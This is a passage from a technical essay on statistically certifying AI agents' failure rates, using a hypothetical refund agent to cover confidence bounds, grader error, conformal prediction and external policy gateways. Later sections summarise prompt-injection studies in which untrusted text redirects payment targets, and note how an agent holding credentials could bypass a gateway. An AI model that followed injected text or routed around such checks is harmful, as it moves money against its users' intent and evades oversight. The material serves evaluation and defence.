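Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. Most statistical software computes the solution as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With 300 requests, one failure raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, two raise it to 2.08% and three to 2.56%. The usual "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the bell curve, doesn't work here because after a test with no failures it gives a margin of zero, and so an upper bound of 0%.

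Some programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 300 requests with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%, so the certificate has to state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

An agent's failure rate also has to be well below the bound for the agent to have a good chance of passing the test. Suppose the shop wants a bound of 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 requests without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass only 37% of the time. The firm could decide before testing to allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 requests.

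### Three hundred requests, ten runs each

Suppose the testing firm samples 300 requests, runs the agent ten times on each because its output varies, and sees no failures. If the firm treats all 3,000 runs as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10%, or up to 100 forbidden refunds a month. If it treats each request as one unit, the bound is 0.99%, or up to 990 refunds worth as much as $198,000. The same test results give bounds that differ by a factor of about ten, depending on which unit the firm counts.

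The smaller figure is wrong because ten runs on one request share the same customer message, order and relevant policy clause. Suppose 0.5% of requests come with a kind of receipt that the agent always misreads, and the agent handles everything else perfectly. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of including no such receipts. The firm would then see 3,000 clean runs and certify a failure rate of at most 0.10% for an agent that makes 500 forbidden payments a month. This method can therefore be wrong 22% of the time, while 95% confidence allows it to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

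The larger figure needs no assumption about how runs on the same request are related. If the firm kept only the first run on each request, it would have 300 independent draws from the population and a bound of 0.99%. The other nine runs on every request also passed, so the firm can attest that a randomly chosen request has at most a 0.99% chance of producing any failure in ten attempts. But it cannot use this to claim a lower failure rate for single attempts without ruling out agents like the one that misreads receipts.

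The firm could try to estimate how alike the runs are. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent runs as about Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) for m runs on each of N requests, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between requests. Sediqin and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on professional tasks. At that value, the firm's 3,000 runs count as about 374 independent runs, and the bound falls only to 0.80%. Even this small improvement relies on an approximate formula and a ρ measured on different tasks. Running the agent once on each of 3,000 requests would have been much better, because it would have justified the 0.10% bound.

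Repeated runs are still useful for finding intermittent failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows that models with similar scores after a few runs per prompt can have substantially different failure rates when each prompt is run many more times. Broadwater treats repeated responses as independent for convenience, and warns that shared server conditions or other links between them may make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

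### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report repeated runs as pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. This suits work such as writing a program, where someone can test ten candidates and keep the one that runs. The shop cannot do this with a refund, because each attempt pays out real money. The relevant measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. For a task that an agent solves with probability s,

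pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k = sᵏ

At s = 0.9, five attempts give a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times, so its pass@5 was 27.6% and its pass^5 was 13.8%. The average success rate of a single run was 19.3%. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, that rate would have given a pass^5 of 0.03%. The real figure is hundreds of times higher because the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. Because of the same clustering, ten runs on one refund request provide little more evidence than one.

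Stronger models are unstable too. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 68 of 180 recorded passes by five agents did not hold up across five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43. Estimates of instability also vary between rounds of testing. In Sonnet's first round, 25.3% of the 87 tasks gave mixed results. In a second round, on a random sample of 50 of those tasks stratified by difficulty and recorded result, 46% did.

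Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures that cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure outcome consistency, they run each task five times, compute (2s − 1)² from its success rate s, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was modest for every model they tested, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. The measure helps find erratic agents, but it cannot replace a failure rate, because a refund agent that paid every forbidden refund would get a perfect score. They report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

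### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the grader catches every forbidden refund. If the grader is instead a language model that misses a fifth of them at random, the firm observes failures at only 0.8 times the true rate, p. With no failures observed in 300 requests, 0.8p is at most 0.99%, so p is at most 0.99% / 0.8 = 1.24%, or 1,240 forbidden refunds a month.

To know that the grader misses a fifth of violations, the firm has to test it on cases experts have already identified as violations. If the grader caught 40 out of 50, its true miss rate could be as high as 32%, which raises the upper bound on the agent's failure rate to 1.45%. Confidence falls from 95% to 90% because the firm now relies on two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong.

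The correction depends on the grader missing failures at random. If the grader and the agent use similar models, both may misread the same clause of the policy, and the grader will then approve exactly the refunds that the agent gets wrong. Dividing by 0.8 does not correct for this. A person should therefore check a random sample of the runs that the grader passed, as well as all the runs that it failed.

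Graders built by specialists make mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Leaving those tasks out raised measured accuracy significantly. Sediqin and colleagues reran each benchmark task's own grading code on the saved output. Two to nine recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes.

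### Choices that flatter the agent

The formulas assume a random sample, a fixed plan and a single test, and each assumption is easy to break without changing any individual result. Using whatever cases are at hand breaks the first. The vendor's demonstration requests are probably clearer than real ones. If an employee approved each payment before it went out, the shop's records of past refunds show how well the agent and the employee did together. Taneja and Weber see no way to recover the agent's unsupervised failure rate from such records alone.

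The firm can also drop inconvenient cases after the test. Sediqin and colleagues measured how often agents gave correct answers with no traceable work behind them. For one model they reached no verdict on 28 of 97 runs, so they reported that its true rate lay between 25.8%, if none of those runs was a violation, and 54.6%, if all of them were. Similarly, if nobody can grade three of the refund agent's 300 requests, its issuer can count them as failures and report an upper bound of 2.56%. Dropping them without saying so would give a bound of about 1%.

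Stopping when the results look good is harder to spot. Suppose the firm keeps testing until it has seen 300 clean requests in a row, then applies the zero-failure formula. An agent that fails on 1% of requests will produce such a streak after about 1,940 requests on average, by a formula that Taneja and Weber give for a similar rule. Unless its failure rate is very high, an agent will eventually pass. The firm should either fix the number of requests in advance or use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated looks at the data and is more useful for monitoring the agent after release.

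Testing several versions causes a related problem. If ten versions of the prompt all fail on 1% of requests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will complete 300 requests without a failure. A certificate that reported only that version's test would state the usual 0.99% bound. To avoid this, the firm can choose the best version on one sample and test it on a fresh one. If it has only one sample, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten versions, which raises the bound to 1.75%.

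Repairing the agent partway through testing has a similar effect. When it fails on a request, its developer will naturally edit the prompt and retry that request. But the edit may cause new failures elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini observe that, for software in general, running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault. The edited agent therefore needs its own test on requests not used in the repair.

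### Dependence between steps

When an agent takes several steps per request, a tester can measure each step's failure rate separately and combine the results. Suppose the agent gets the order lookup wrong on 0.1% of requests, the reading of the policy on 1% and the payment on 0.1%, and that any of these errors leads to a forbidden refund. If the errors are independent, the combined failure rate is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 1.198%. Whether or not they are independent, it cannot exceed the sum of the three rates, 1.2%. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this kind of bound to combine safety checks at different stages in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They say it is still an open problem how to get valid bounds for each stage from runs that are not independent.

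Dependence matters much more when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a second model to check every refund, and each model on its own would approve a forbidden refund on 1% of requests. If their errors are independent, both would approve a forbidden refund on 0.01% of requests. If the same requests are hard for both, the figure could be as high as 1%. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even separately developed programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard and that the other program is more likely to fail too. In the experiments they cite, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

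The testing firm can avoid both problems by testing the agent and its checker as one system and counting one result per request. It then needs no assumption about what happens between the steps.

### Getting a lower bound from fewer runs

The firm can legitimately test the refund agent with fewer runs, because the agent can fail only on requests that the policy forbids. Suppose these make up 10% of all requests. If the firm runs the agent on 300 of them and sees no failures, it can attest a failure rate of at most 0.99% within that group, and so at most 0.099% of all requests. The same bound would otherwise take 3,000 runs. But someone has to find the 300, which means sorting through about 3,000 randomly chosen requests. The method saves money if the agent is expensive to run, or if a simple database query can do most of the sorting, but it saves little if a person has to read each request.

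With access to the model's internal scores, a tester can learn about failures too rare to appear in a sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) treats all possible replies to one fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The paper's program uses patterns in the model's internal values to explore the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the replies that a separate checker marks as harmful. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, provided the checker is right.

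In one experiment on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for their probability. With the same limit of 1,000 generated tokens, the new method gave a proven lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. This refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful reply to that prompt, but a certificate needs an upper bound. To get one from the tree, the program would have to account for nearly all the harmless replies as well, and their number grows exponentially with length. The method also covers only one prompt, whereas most of the uncertainty about the refund agent comes from the variety of requests.

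Nazeri and colleagues mention several earlier methods for estimating rare failures. Some sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and adjust for the difference, and others use a trained predictor of harm to guide the sampling. These methods can produce estimates from far fewer runs but, according to the researchers, have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. An issuer could use them to look for failures before the formal test, but not to compute the bound it signs. Conformal prediction instead sends doubtful cases to a person, so the agent decides fewer of them.

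### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even one failure in a million is far too many. A widely quoted limit for civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure.

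Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyze from one program, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times.

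Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The refund agent partly fits, since a testing firm can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs five minutes to grade a refund, the 3 million runs needed for a one-in-a-million bound would take 250,000 hours to grade. The shop also receives only 3 million real requests in two and a half years, so the firm would have to invent many of its cases, and invented cases may not resemble real ones.

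In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. They thought the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. What a test can support depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. International standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

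The usual reply is that engineers judge a system not only on test results but also on how it was built and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much such knowledge helps. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. To that observer, after 300 clean requests, the refund agent would have a 0.3% chance of getting through a month of 100,000 requests without a forbidden payment.

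In the simplest version of their model, prior knowledge works like extra clean runs. If the firm has evidence about the refund agent worth 2,700 clean requests, 300 more bring the bound down to 0.10%. But the 2,700 is hard to justify. A clean record from the previous version of the agent would count in full only if the new version behaved the same way, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. A good record of certifying other agents doesn't help much. If all ten agents that the firm certified earlier met their bounds, and the firm started with no other knowledge, the probability that the next one will is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, but the gain falls short of the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the hardest requirements.

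Prior evidence is much more useful when it supports a claim that a component has no faults at all. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice and proofs support this kind of claim, since they are weak evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied the idea to pairs of components, one complex and one simple enough that it may have no faults. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the resulting formula as arithmetic that any engineer can do. The probability that the pair fails is at most the failure rate of the complex component multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains any fault.

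Suppose a short program blocks refunds on orders older than 30 days, and an assessor who has reviewed and proved its code is 95% sure that it has no faults. If the refund agent tries to pay late refunds on at most 0.99% of requests, the combined bound on late refunds is 0.99% × 5%, or about 0.05% of requests. Multiplying is safer here than with two language models because whether the program has a fault does not depend on how difficult a request is. The calculation covers only rules that such a program can check, such as a 30-day limit but not "lightly used". It also cannot apply to the language model itself, at least when the model samples from its whole vocabulary, because the temperature formula gives every token, including "approve", a probability above zero.

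## Conformal bounds on individual decisions

A failure rate describes the refund agent's record over a whole population of requests. It doesn't help the shop decide whether to let the agent settle a particular request, even though some are plainly easier than others. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold on some signal of doubt, such as the model's own probabilities. The agent acts on the requests that pass and hands the rest to an employee. A short proof bounds how often this procedure goes wrong, however poor the signal is. But the proof relies on an assumption that agents easily break, and it bounds a slightly different quantity from the one a shop would choose.

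### Setting the threshold

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies split conformal prediction, the standard version, to groups of language models that debate exam questions. The same steps work for refund requests. Suppose the right answer to each request is either "pay" or "decline", and the agent gives a probability for each answer.

1. The testing firm samples 499 past requests, and experts decide the right answer to each.
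2. The firm runs the agent on every request and records a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. It sorts the scores and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold. With n = 499 cases and an error target α of 10%, this is 500 × 0.9, so the 450th smallest score.
4. For a new request, the agent keeps every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If exactly one answer is left, the agent acts on it. Otherwise an employee decides.

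If the 450th score is 0.7, the agent keeps any answer to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. If it gives "pay" 85% and "decline" 15%, it keeps only "pay" and the refund goes out. If it gives them 60% and 40%, it keeps both and the request goes to an employee. A threshold below 0.5 can leave no answer, which Wang and colleagues treat as an anomaly that needs a full review.

The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new request in with the 499 old ones wouldn't change their joint distribution. If it holds, the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the sorted list. It has a 450/500, or 90%, chance of falling among the first 450, and whenever it does, the answers the agent keeps include the right one. This is true even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities leave more requests with two answers,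 which means more work for the shop.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on professional exam questions with ten options each. In 586 test cases, all three models ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer. With a 5% error target, the conformal rule would have sent 81.9% of these cases to a person. Simpler rules, such as a tuned cutoff on the top probability, caught about as many. The conformal rule's advantage is its guarantee, which matters more to a certificate issuer than to a company that only wants fewer mistakes.

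The 90% is an average over both new requests and the samples of 499 cases that the firm might have drawn. Each sample gives a different threshold, and so a different true coverage, which is the share of new requests for which the agent keeps the right answer. Coverage varies around 90% from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 501), or about 1.3 percentage points. About 7% of samples give coverage below 88%, and the firm can't tell from its 499 cases whether it has drawn one of them. To be 95% confident that its own threshold covers at least 90% of requests, the firm can use the 461st smallest score instead of the 450th, but the agent will then hand over more requests.

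### Errors among the requests the agent settles

An agent with 90% coverage can be wrong on more than 10% of the requests it settles itself. Suppose that it receives 1,000 new requests, settles 600, and hands over the other 400 because both possible answers remained. Those 400 cannot be misses, because one of the two answers is right. All of the roughly 100 misses are therefore among the 600 requests it settled, so it is wrong on about 17% of them. If it had settled only 400 requests with the same number of misses, it would have been wrong on about 25%.

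With more than two possible answers, some of the misses fall among the cases that go to a person, so the difference is smaller. But the guarantee still doesn't cover the agent's accuracy when it acts, as Wang and colleagues stress. In their experiments, when a case came down to one answer before the final round, that answer was right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. The method does not guarantee these rates for other questions.

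*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives an example in which the difference would matter legally. A hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers its clinical assistant releases to fail a check. A limit on errors across all the assistant's outputs, including those it holds back, would not show that the hospital is complying. The shop is in a similar position, because the requests the agent settles are the ones where money can go out without anyone reviewing it.

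Conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over all requests. If 8% of the shop's requests are in Spanish, the agent could miss the right answer on every one of them and still reach 90% overall by covering about 98% of the rest. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) addresses a similar risk in a collection of programming tasks, 46% of which come from one software project. It calibrates each project separately because a pooled threshold could hide failures in the small ones. The shop could do the same for each language, but it could not extend the guarantee to each individual request. Hu and Su (2026) note in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that earlier work has proved that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data.

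### Bounding the average loss

Coverage counts a wrongly declined refund and a wrongly paid one as the same kind of error, but the refund certificate counts only forbidden payments. Conformal risk control lets the firm choose which errors to count. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal prediction as the special case of this method where the loss is 1 when the prediction set omits the right answer and 0 otherwise. The general method works with any loss between 0 and 1, as long as making the threshold stricter never increases the loss.

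Suppose the agent attaches a doubt score to each payment and pays without review only if the score is at most τ. The loss L is 1 if this pays a forbidden refund, and 0 if the payment is allowed, the agent declines or an employee takes over. The firm chooses the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 treats the next request as if it were certain to end in a forbidden refund. If the requests are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is then at most α. With 499 past cases and a budget of 1%, the firm can loosen the threshold as long as no more than four of those cases would have ended in forbidden refunds. It could also define the loss as the amount wrongly paid divided by $200, and a 1% budget would then limit wrong payments to an average of $2 per request.

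Even if none of the past cases caused a loss, the left side of the formula would still be 1/(n + 1), so the firm cannot certify a budget below that floor. With 499 cases the floor is 0.2%, or 200 forbidden refunds a month. Certifying a budget of 0.1% takes 999 cases, even for a flawless agent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that the same floor in conformal prediction does not depend on the agent's quality.

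The conformal guarantee is a weaker claim than an ordinary test's upper confidence bound, even though its floor of 0.2% is lower than the 0.6% bound that 499 clean runs give. Suppose the doubt score gives every request the same value. The threshold then lets the agent pay either every request or none, and with a 0.2% budget the agent may pay only if all 499 past cases are clean. An agent that pays a forbidden refund on 0.4% of requests would have 499 clean cases 13.5% of the time. Averaged over all the samples the shop might have drawn, the expected loss is 13.5% × 0.4%, or 0.054%, well within the budget. That average is low only because the agent usually stays off, and whenever the shop does switch it on, the failure rate is 0.4%, twice the budget.

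A confidence bound limits how often this can happen. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions of the rule. In the stricter version, the firm chooses the largest threshold at which the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate stays within the budget.

| With 499 labeled requests | Bound on the average loss | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds allowed in the sample at a 1% budget | 4 | 1 |
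| Smallest budget the firm can certify | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Statement the issuer can sign | We set this threshold by a procedure that keeps the chance of a forbidden refund on the next request, averaged over calibration samples, at or below 1%. | With 95% confidence, the agent with this threshold pays a forbidden refund on at most 1% of requests of this kind. |

A shop with one agent and one threshold needs the statement on the right, because only that one is a rate claim about its agent. The statement on the left describes the procedure. It would suit someone with a stake in many separately calibrated agents, whose good and bad samples would tend to average out.

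### A safe average over unsafe fields

An agent acts by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as the account that receives a payment, the amount and a message to the customer. Some fields are much more dangerous than others. An email from a stranger may reasonably influence the text of a reply, but it should never determine where money goes. Rahman and colleagues therefore sort fields by role. Targets determine where a payment or message goes, credentials give access, commands run programs and content is ordinary text. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the system lets the new value through.

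In their data, targets make up about 12% of all fields. A guarantee that at most 1% of fields overall are violated allows every violation to fall on a target, so up to 1% / 0.12, or about 8%, of targets could be violated. An overall budget also failed to protect targets in experiments that replayed recorded runs of six models under attack on AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle banking, office work and travel. With GPT-4o and an overall budget of 10%, 10.5% of target fields were violated. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, another model's overall violation rate was 2.9% even though every attacked target field got through.

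The remedy is to calibrate each role on its own examples. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields per model, which gives floors of 0.2% to 0.7%, low enough for a 1% budget. At that budget, average target violations ranged from 0.0% to 0.3%. The doubt score in this trial was computed using the attacker's text, which a real system would not have. A score computed without that text did about as well with a budget of 2%.

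Credentials were too rare to certify separately at a 1% budget. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 of them, and even with 22 examples, the lowest budget that can be certified is 1/23, or 4.3%. The researchers instead pooled credentials with targets and commands. They saw no credential violations, but the pooled guarantee does not cover credentials alone, for the same reason that the overall guarantee did not cover targets. They estimated that a 1% claim at 95% confidence would take about 300 credential fields, and all six models together supplied about 91.

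Protection also made the agents less useful. They completed 35.1% of their tasks without any defense, 25.2% when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, and 9.9% when it rejected every suspicious call. These are estimates from recordings, so they leave out anything the agents might have done next to recover.

A low overall violation rate in the refund certificate also wouldn't show that the agent resists attacks. In the benchmark, the overall rate was close to the rate under attack because attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the runs' target fields. But in a shop, perhaps one request in a thousand is an attempt to redirect a payment, so the agent could fall for every attempt and still keep its violation rate at 0.1%. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields only, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. For the destination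 account, a simpler option is a fixed rule that refunds only the card used for the purchase.

### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su tested whether a conformal guarantee still holds once a model reads other models' opinions. They calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. Then they showed the models the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage rose slightly when the other agents disagreed with one another or agreed on the right answer.

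Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system. Its overall coverage was still 76%, but coverage was again worse on some questions, falling from 87% to 47% on a group about which the system was less sure. They then applied Wang and colleagues' rule of acting only when one answer is left. When the conversation had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time instead of asking a person. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

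With its own threshold, Google's Gemma-2-9B stayed at about 90% overall, while the smaller Qwen model fell to 61%. Another method of choosing which answers to keep had no comparable drop, but it would have been of little practical use because it kept nearly all four options on most questions. Newer models may resist this kind of pressure better, though neither size nor confidence protected the models in this study.

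The questions stayed the same, but the probability that the models gave to the right answer changed, and the threshold had been set from the probabilities they gave when answering alone. An issuer should therefore calibrate the refund agent with the same context it will have in use. If the shop later adds a second agent whose comments the first one reads, the old threshold no longer carries a guarantee, even if the customers and the policy stay the same.

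### Why an agent's own steps are not exchangeable

An agent can also break exchangeability without outside interference. To settle one request, the refund agent may look up the order, ask the customer whether the seal was broken, read a clause of the policy and then decide. The customer replies only because the agent asked, and looking up the wrong order at the first step would change the information available at every later step. Reordering these steps, or mixing them with steps from other requests, would therefore change their joint distribution. If the firm calibrated on 499 steps from 100 requests as if they were separate cases, the proof would not apply.

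Valid error limits for each step would not establish how often whole requests succeed either, because that depends on whether the errors fall on the same requests. The same problem arises when a tester combines step-by-step failure rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that an agent's confidence can be accurate at every step but misleading about the whole run.

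The same problem arises over a longer timescale when an agent learns from its own decisions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) considers controllers that revise their policy after each episode. A threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy leads to different situations. If the shop retrained the refund agent every month on the previous month's cases, it would have this problem each time.

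### Repairs and what they assume

The dependence between steps has the cleanest solution, which is to count each complete run as one case. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give every step a risk score S between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into one for the run:

S_run = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − Sₘ)

If the order lookup scores 0.02, the reading of the policy 0.10 and the payment 0.05, the run scores 0.16. The firm then applies conformal risk control to complete runs. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable. The agent therefore must not carry memories from one customer to the next unless the calibration reproduces that carryover. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does something similar for a two-armed robot by taking the highest score in each run. It warns that worn hardware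 or a change in how people operate the robot would still undermine the guarantee. The method also needs more data, since each of the 499 cases must now be a complete request with expert answers.

Reweighting is meant for a change in the mix of requests. Suppose gift returns made up 10% of the calibration cases but make up 40% of requests in January. The firm can give each old gift return a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 2/3, then compute the threshold from the weighted scores. Opoku and Banahene measure the loss of information by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. Here the 499 cases have an effective sample size of about 250.

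This assumes that the firm knows the weights, and that for a given kind of request, the right answers and the agent's scores are distributed as before. Both are hard to ensure. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) call it infeasible to estimate such weights directly from text. They instead convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Such weighting doesn't help if the shop changes its return policy, because the right answers then change. It also wouldn't have helped in Hu and Su's experiment, because the questions were identical and every weight would have been 1.

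When the change comes from the agent's own policy, the weights are easier to find. Prinster and colleagues observe that a developer can calculate exactly how likely the old and new versions are to take each action, and the ratio of the two is the weight. They use this ratio to limit how far a new version may depart from one already known to be safe. Their method assumes a stationary environment, so customers must respond to a given action as they did before. A shop that rents a closed model may be unable to obtain the probabilities. The guarantee is again an average, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) notes that it need not hold for a particular calibration set. That paper's method gives a high-probability guarantee instead, but only in the limit of many rounds of data.

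Rahman and colleagues show that if the firm does nothing about a change, the expected loss can exceed the budget by as much as the total variation distance between old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. With a budget of 1% and a distance of 5%, the bound becomes 6%. The firm usually can't measure this distance without labeled cases from the new conditions, and if it has enough of those, it can recalibrate.

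Recalibration requires the fewest assumptions. *C-GRPO* (2026) recalibrates a model periodically during training and explains that the guarantee holds at each checkpoint because the model is fixed before it is rerun on the calibration cases. The shop would likewise have to freeze the agent and pay for new expert answers. Answering 499 cases at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. The shop would also have to choose the cases at random from all new requests. Using only requests that employees have already decided would be cheaper but would leave out the agent's confident mistakes.

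Recalibration can also restore the guarantee by leaving the agent almost nothing to decide. When Hu and Su recalibrated on answers given under pressure from other agents, coverage returned to 90%, but the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%. At that rate, the shop's employees would have to decide 96,400 of its 100,000 monthly requests. Recalibration also requires knowing in advance which conditions the agent will face, and someone trying to deceive the agent can change them after the calibration.

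Some methods adjust the threshold continuously instead. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tightens or loosens it as errors appear. This keeps the long-run share of errors near the target without assuming exchangeability, but it cannot rule out a bad action at any given moment. Khosravi and Huo object that a good average later does not undo an early cluster of failures. Their method bounds the failure rate among released answers at every point in time, with high probability. It assumes limited drift and a verifier that grades each answer immediately, but the shop may not discover a forbidden refund until an audit weeks later.

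A system can meet any limit on its errors by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires guarantees both that at most a stated share of answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a stated share of requests. If the data cannot support both, the issuer refuses to certify the system. In 1,024 simulated settings where the mix of cases had changed, the procedure certified 583 when given the exact weights to correct for the change, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. A method that simply inserted the estimated weights into the formula violated its guarantees to a statistically significant degree in 662 settings.

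The procedure was also tested on a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, and it gave no guarantee. The shop's testing firm may also have to withhold a guarantee if the shop wants the agent to settle at least 60% of January's requests with no more than 1% of those decisions wrong.

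## Certifying limits enforced from outside the model

If the testing firm cannot show that the refund agent's failure rate is low enough, the shop can still use ordinary software to make some failures impossible. The agent moves money only by sending a request to a payment server, and the server can reject any refund above $200. A limit claim is about that server, so it holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. It also holds if the model changes, which is useful to a shop that rents a closed model and may never find out that the vendor has replaced it.

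### Testing the gate instead of the model

To certify the $200 limit, the firm reads the code that compares the amount with $200 and tests it on awkward inputs, such as $200.01, a negative amount, an amount in yen, or no amount. One run of each is enough because this code gives the same answer every time. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way and conclude that it will decline a particular refund.

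Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gate of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against written rules before letting it through. The example in *Understanding Cedar policies* is a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule printed below that description permits only amounts less than 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The slip is harmless, but an issuer who relied on the English description would certify a limit that the gateway does not enforce.

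The gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, but, as AWS explains on its security blog, it covers only the tool traffic that passes through it. If the refund agent also had a password for the payment processor, or could run a script that reached the processor, it could bypass the $200 rule. So the firm has to check every way the agent could move money, which will probably take longer than checking the rule. The firm should also find out who can edit the rule, and list the rule's hash in the agent's manifest so that the shop can detect an edit.

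Even a perfectly enforced limit on the size of each refund does little to reduce total losses. With a $200 limit, the shop could still lose $20 million in a month if it received 100,000 requests that month.

### Which rules code can check

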